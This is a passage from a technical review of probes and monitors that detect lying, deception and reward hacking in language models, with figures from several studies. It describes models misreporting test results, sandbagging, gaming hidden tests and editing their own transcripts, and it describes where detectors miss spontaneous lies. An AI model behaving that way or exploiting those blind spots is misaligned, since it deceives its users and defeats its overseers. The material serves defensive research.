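Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception more narrowly, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish something. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be responding to the name.

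Deception doesn't require a false statement. If an agent runs 50 tests, the last ten fail, and it reports only "The first 40 tests passed", the report is true but omits the failures. Smith and colleagues consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, since falsehoods are easier to produce for testing. Such a detector would have no falsehood to detect in the agent's report.

### One sentence in three contexts

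Suppose a coding agent writes "All the tests passed", although one test failed.

| Context | Is the sentence deceptive? | What the activations could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| A fault cut off the test log, so the agent saw only passes | No, it is a mistake | Passing tests |
| The agent saw the failure and wants the user to accept its work | Yes | The failure, and a report that contradicts it |
| The user asked for a scene in which a programmer misleads her manager about a failed test | No, it is fiction | The failure, a report that contradicts it, and the fictional setting |

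The sentence is the same in all three cases, so no classifier can separate them from the sentence alone. Activations can differ because attention brings in the context, but a text classifier that reads the whole conversation also has access to the log and the request for a scene.

If the developer builds a difference-of-means direction from the first two contexts, the direction may measure only whether a test failed. The fictional scene would then score as high as the real lie. Adding fictional scenes to the honest examples would help, but the direction might then measure whether the text is a story.

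Timing is also a problem, because a false claim such as "All of the tests passed" is complete only at its last word. The opening "All" could also begin an honest sentence, such as "All but one of the tests passed". If an alarm goes off halfway through dangerous instructions, the system can still withhold the rest, but an alarm at the end of a one-sentence lie protects the reader only if the system has held the sentence back.

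### Probes trained on instructed lies

The easiest way to collect labelled examples is to tell a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on examples collected this way in 2025. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) summarises how they then tested the probes on scenarios where a model deceives without being told to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

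Testing on uninstructed deception is essential because the honest and deceptive training examples also differ in their instructions. A probe could separate them perfectly just by detecting the instruction to deceive.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which studies a lie detector that helps train other models, gives the clearest evidence of how much this matters. Its test set combined spontaneous lies with lies that followed an added instruction.

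| Model | AUROC on all deceptive responses | Spontaneous lies flagged at the working threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.98 | 2% |

The detector separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies. An overall AUROC can hide such a failure because it is an average weighted by the number of each kind of lie. For example, if 95% of the lies were prompted and had an AUROC of 1, and the other 5% had an AUROC of 0.6, the overall figure would be

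$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.98$$

The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. That reasoning is fair, but operators mainly need help with subtle lies, since a reader or a guard model may catch the obvious ones.

The wording of the prompts can also affect a probe's performance much more than the choice of training data, layer or aggregation rule. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Matching probes to kinds of deception improved AUROC over the baseline by up to 0.108, compared with 0.032 when one probe was selected for all kinds.

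The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each match after seeing the results. In their experiments on synthetic data, though, targeted probes often beat the baseline when the kind of deception was known in advance. A similarity monitor could take the same targeted approach by using several references, but each one would add false alarms.

### Whether the labels are right

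Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to better deception detectors is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label. They use MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict facts they have stated or received. In one case, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also wrote stage directions describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably writing fiction.

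Researchers also asked several models whether they would expect to receive MASK's prompts in real use. Most models found most parts of MASK far less plausible than a sample of genuine system prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so their answers don't establish how they treated the prompts when responding to them. The insider-trading scenario is similarly ambiguous because its prompt gives the model a detailed role as a trading bot.

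A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept that identity under ordinary questioning. In the MASK role-plays, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its real identity. If the prompt changed how Gemini represented itself, Gemini was not lying when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

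Researchers could instead label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest if the model doesn't write down its intention, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising words about deceiving people. The test would not show whether the detector catches unstated deception, for which an activation monitor would be most valuable.

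Wrong labels distort accuracy figures in both directions. Suppose a detector ranks every lie above every honest answer. Among the responses labelled deceptive, a share $e_1$ are really honest, and among those labelled honest, a share $e_0$ are really deceptive. If the mistakes are random, the measured result is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{e_1 + e_0}{2}$$

With 10% of the labels wrong in each group, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.90. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as labelling every role-play as a lie, a detector that learns the same pattern would look better than it is.

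### Lies of a new kind

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies, groups them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that work on one kind often fail on another, especially when nothing in the transcript exposes the lie. A lie about a test failure recorded in the log would be easier to detect than a lie about something represented only inside the model.

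One possible explanation is that earlier detectors learned from artificial lies that their models would not have told on their own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting about 200,000 labelled examples of models' own answers in 12 settings. They asked a question neutrally to find out what the model stated as true, then asked again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% in one sycophancy setting. Some apparent sycophancy was only random variation between answers.

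They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to predict whether an answer was a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for kinds of lie included in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, and adding more variety to the training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. But training on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw with text characters did help detect deliberately weak chess moves. Both involve pretending to lack an ability, so the detectors seem to have learned that pattern rather than anything common to all lies.

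These were fine-tuned language models, so the results don't directly measure how well an activation direction generalises, but they do show that real, varied examples aren't enough by themselves. Qwen3-235B did better still, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to judge whether an answer was a lie. Most of the models Hopkins and colleagues tested did better when asked to judge "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about their own conduct. Any activation monitor for lies should therefore be compared with a large model that reads the transcript.

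*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes on a dataset of personas that contradict facts, and identifies the make-up of their training data as the biggest difference among them. According to the paper, some probes described as deception detectors effectively learned to detect lies. Probes also differ in where they read the activation. One probe described in the paper reads the token that marks the end of the model's turn, so it can check a finished answer but can't warn the operator while the model is writing it.

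### Reward hacking, token by token

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* comes closest to a live score for a kind of dishonesty. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They gave each model two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour. One adapter was trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking.

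The monitor works as follows:

1. Read the activations from the last four layers at each token.
2. Convert them into features with sparse autoencoders, then standardise and compress the features.
3. Use a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that the activation came from the hacking adapter.
4. Average the probabilities over all tokens and layers, and classify the response as hacking if the average is at least 0.5.

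When a response includes written reasoning, the fourth step averages the per-token scores over the whole reasoning passage, so the decision comes only when the reasoning is finished.

The researchers trained more adapters on mixtures of the two datasets to test the monitor on unfamiliar cases. They compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The table shows the F1 scores for answers without written reasoning.

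| Reward-hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The average score also rose as the share of hacking examples increased, although this effect levelled off in Qwen. The monitor therefore measures something about the adapter's training. It is less clear whether it can pick out individual hacks. If GPT-4o gave nearly all of an adapter's answers the same label, a monitor could match most of those labels by treating every answer from that adapter the same way.

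The training labels also leave it unclear whether the classifier detects hacking or differences in style. Every token from the hacking adapter is labeled as hacking, including "the" and "of", and the two adapters learned from different collections of text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, found a related problem in lie detectors that use text embeddings to find sandbagging. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because they had learned which model wrote the text.

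How the reward-hacking score changed during reasoning depended on the model. It was high early and then fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when hacking examples made up 5% or 10% of the adapter's training data and was more even with larger shares. These patterns held across reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

Averaging the score over the whole output can hide a late rise. If the score is 0.2 for the first 384 tokens and 0.9 for the last 128, the average is 0.375, below the alarm threshold, even though the final quarter looks strongly like hacking. An exponential moving average would help, but the developer would have to choose the rule separately for each model. The researchers also didn't mark where each hack began, so the results don't show how long detection takes after a hack starts.

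Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers the much larger models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three benchmarks for AI agents, the company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when the instructions required the model to solve the problem. A narrower definition would presumably give lower rates.

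Goodfire built a difference-of-means direction from simple, artificial code examples. It then searched internet text for passages that scored highly on this direction, to find out what it represented. One passage described computers that manufacturers had built to do well only on speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information for later use. The direction evidently has something to do with gaming a measure, and these passages are better evidence of that than accuracy on similar code examples alone.

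But those passages only discuss cheating. An honest answer explaining how people manipulate exam results might score just as high. This is the topic problem described in the section on harmful output. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

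As with harmful output, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is. A monitor that works well during training, where hacking may be common, could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

### Following a concept through written reasoning

Concept Walk applies cosine similarity to the question of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, tested it on Qwen3-4B with requests to a music assistant, some of them hateful or otherwise harmful. They built a difference-of-means direction from matched safe and unsafe requests. For each step $s$ of the model's reasoning, they averaged the activations of its tokens and compared the result with the safety direction $v$:

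$$\alpha_s = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t \in T_s} h_t,\; v\right)$$

Here $T_s$ is the set of tokens in the step. The result is one score per reasoning step, which is slower than a score per token but less sensitive to individual words.

Li and colleagues then inserted a fluent but flawed step near the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue. They call a case "hard" if the insertion changed the final decision and "easy" if it did not. In hard cases, the similarity score shifted for several steps, often well past the inserted text, while in easy cases it moved briefly and returned to its earlier course. For example, a flawed step about a request for classic rock songs changed both the score and the decision, while one about a playlist for a bar crawl had only a temporary effect.

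The researchers interpret a lasting shift as evidence that the model used the reasoning, and a temporary one as evidence that it didn't. The insertion makes this stronger evidence than watching a score alone, because the researchers know exactly what changed. However, they chose the direction partly because it can suppress or induce refusals. If an insertion makes the model refuse a song request, similarity to a direction connected to refusal should shift whether or not that direction measures safety reasoning.

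A score that fades during normal reasoning is much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. The model may have finished assessing safety and moved on to choosing songs. The current activation doesn't have to keep representing the earlier conclusion, because attention can retrieve it from previous tokens later. Cosine similarity can also fall when the safety component hasn't changed. An activation that extends 3 units along the reference and 4 units at right angles to it has a cosine of 0.6. If new content increases the second part to 8 units and leaves the first at 3, the cosine falls to 0.35.

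Li and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause of the fading score. They built the safety direction with the model's reasoning mode off and used it with that mode on, so the model may have represented safety differently. Their results also come from one small model, and few cases with harmful requests remained after filtering. To investigate a fading score, a researcher would need to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too.

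### Detecting an error without correcting it

A model often gives a false answer because it lacks knowledge, and its output probabilities may already reflect its uncertainty. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared linear probes with output confidence on 500 trivia questions. They measured confidence by combining the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer and adjusting for length. The probe figures use the best result from the first five positions.

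| Model | Probe AUROC | Output confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap in these results is 0.101, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157 for the same model. Either way, a developer who wants to detect factual errors should test output confidence first, since it requires no training or access to activations.

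The probe has the advantage of being able to produce a score before the first answer token. At that point, its AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. Roy and colleagues report that the early signal was significantly stronger than the signal four tokens later in these two models. The Pythia result is not significant after a standard correction for testing seven models, although they report that it is. Its p-value of 0.012 is above the corrected limit of 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The evidence for the early peak is weak, though the peak may be real.

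Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. Their direction was the difference between the average activations of correct and wrong answers, and they tried six multiples in each model. Steering didn't correct any wrong answers. The direction may only correlate with errors, or adding it at one layer and position may be too crude. A simpler explanation is that the models often lacked the right answer. Pythia-160M answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and adding a general direction for truth couldn't supply the thousands of facts it was missing.

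Steering might work better for lies, since a model that lies already represents the correct answer. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that the directions useful for detecting deception can differ from those useful for controlling it, so reversing the detected direction may not make an answer honest. The system could instead look up the answer or decline to give one when a factual error is probable, and pass the conversation to a reviewer when a lie is suspected.

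### Whether the signal survives training

The best argument for using activations is that the score doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Hopkins and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated a lie when asked about it directly. Goodfire reports that agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to alter their own transcripts. An agent can't hide its activations from a monitor by editing a transcript, although further training can change the activations.

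In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how training affects lie detectors. They first checked whether existing "model organisms", models trained to show a particular fault, represented the opposite of what they said. Many did not, which makes earlier results from them hard to interpret. The team therefore trained 13 new ones and used the models' written reasoning to verify what they represented as true.

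The study compared a language model that judges the written reasoning with three other detectors, two of which use activation probes. The study's own probe is applied by asking the model whether it lied in its last message and reading the activation where it answers yes or no. The training examples include models that lie and confess as well as models that lie and deny it. Honest models and lying models that deny it both answer "no", so the probe can't succeed by recognising the answer alone. But the follow-up question makes the probe unsuitable for scoring every token.

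The detectors generally worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. This fits the earlier results on spontaneous lies. A detector may depend on signs of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when the tendency comes from training. The 13 models are artificial, and deception that develops by accident might look different.

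Using a detector during training is also difficult because each update can change the activations it reads. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* avoids this in its main experiments by scoring each response with the original model's activations. That keeps the reference stable, but it requires a second pass through the original model and doesn't measure the state of the model that wrote the answer. The paper also repeats some tests with a probe trained entirely on the updated model's activations. An operator who monitors the live model would need to train a new probe on newly labelled lies after each major update.

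*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses interviews with experts to examine the wider problem of how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring system follows its activation probes with a model-based reviewer that looks for signs of deception in recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. An investigative agent can then examine suspicious cases in more detail. A deception score could serve as a similar first filter elsewhere if the operator also reviews a random sample of the responses that the score does not flag. Without that sample, a monitor that caught only 2% of spontaneous lies would produce few alarms and could appear to work.
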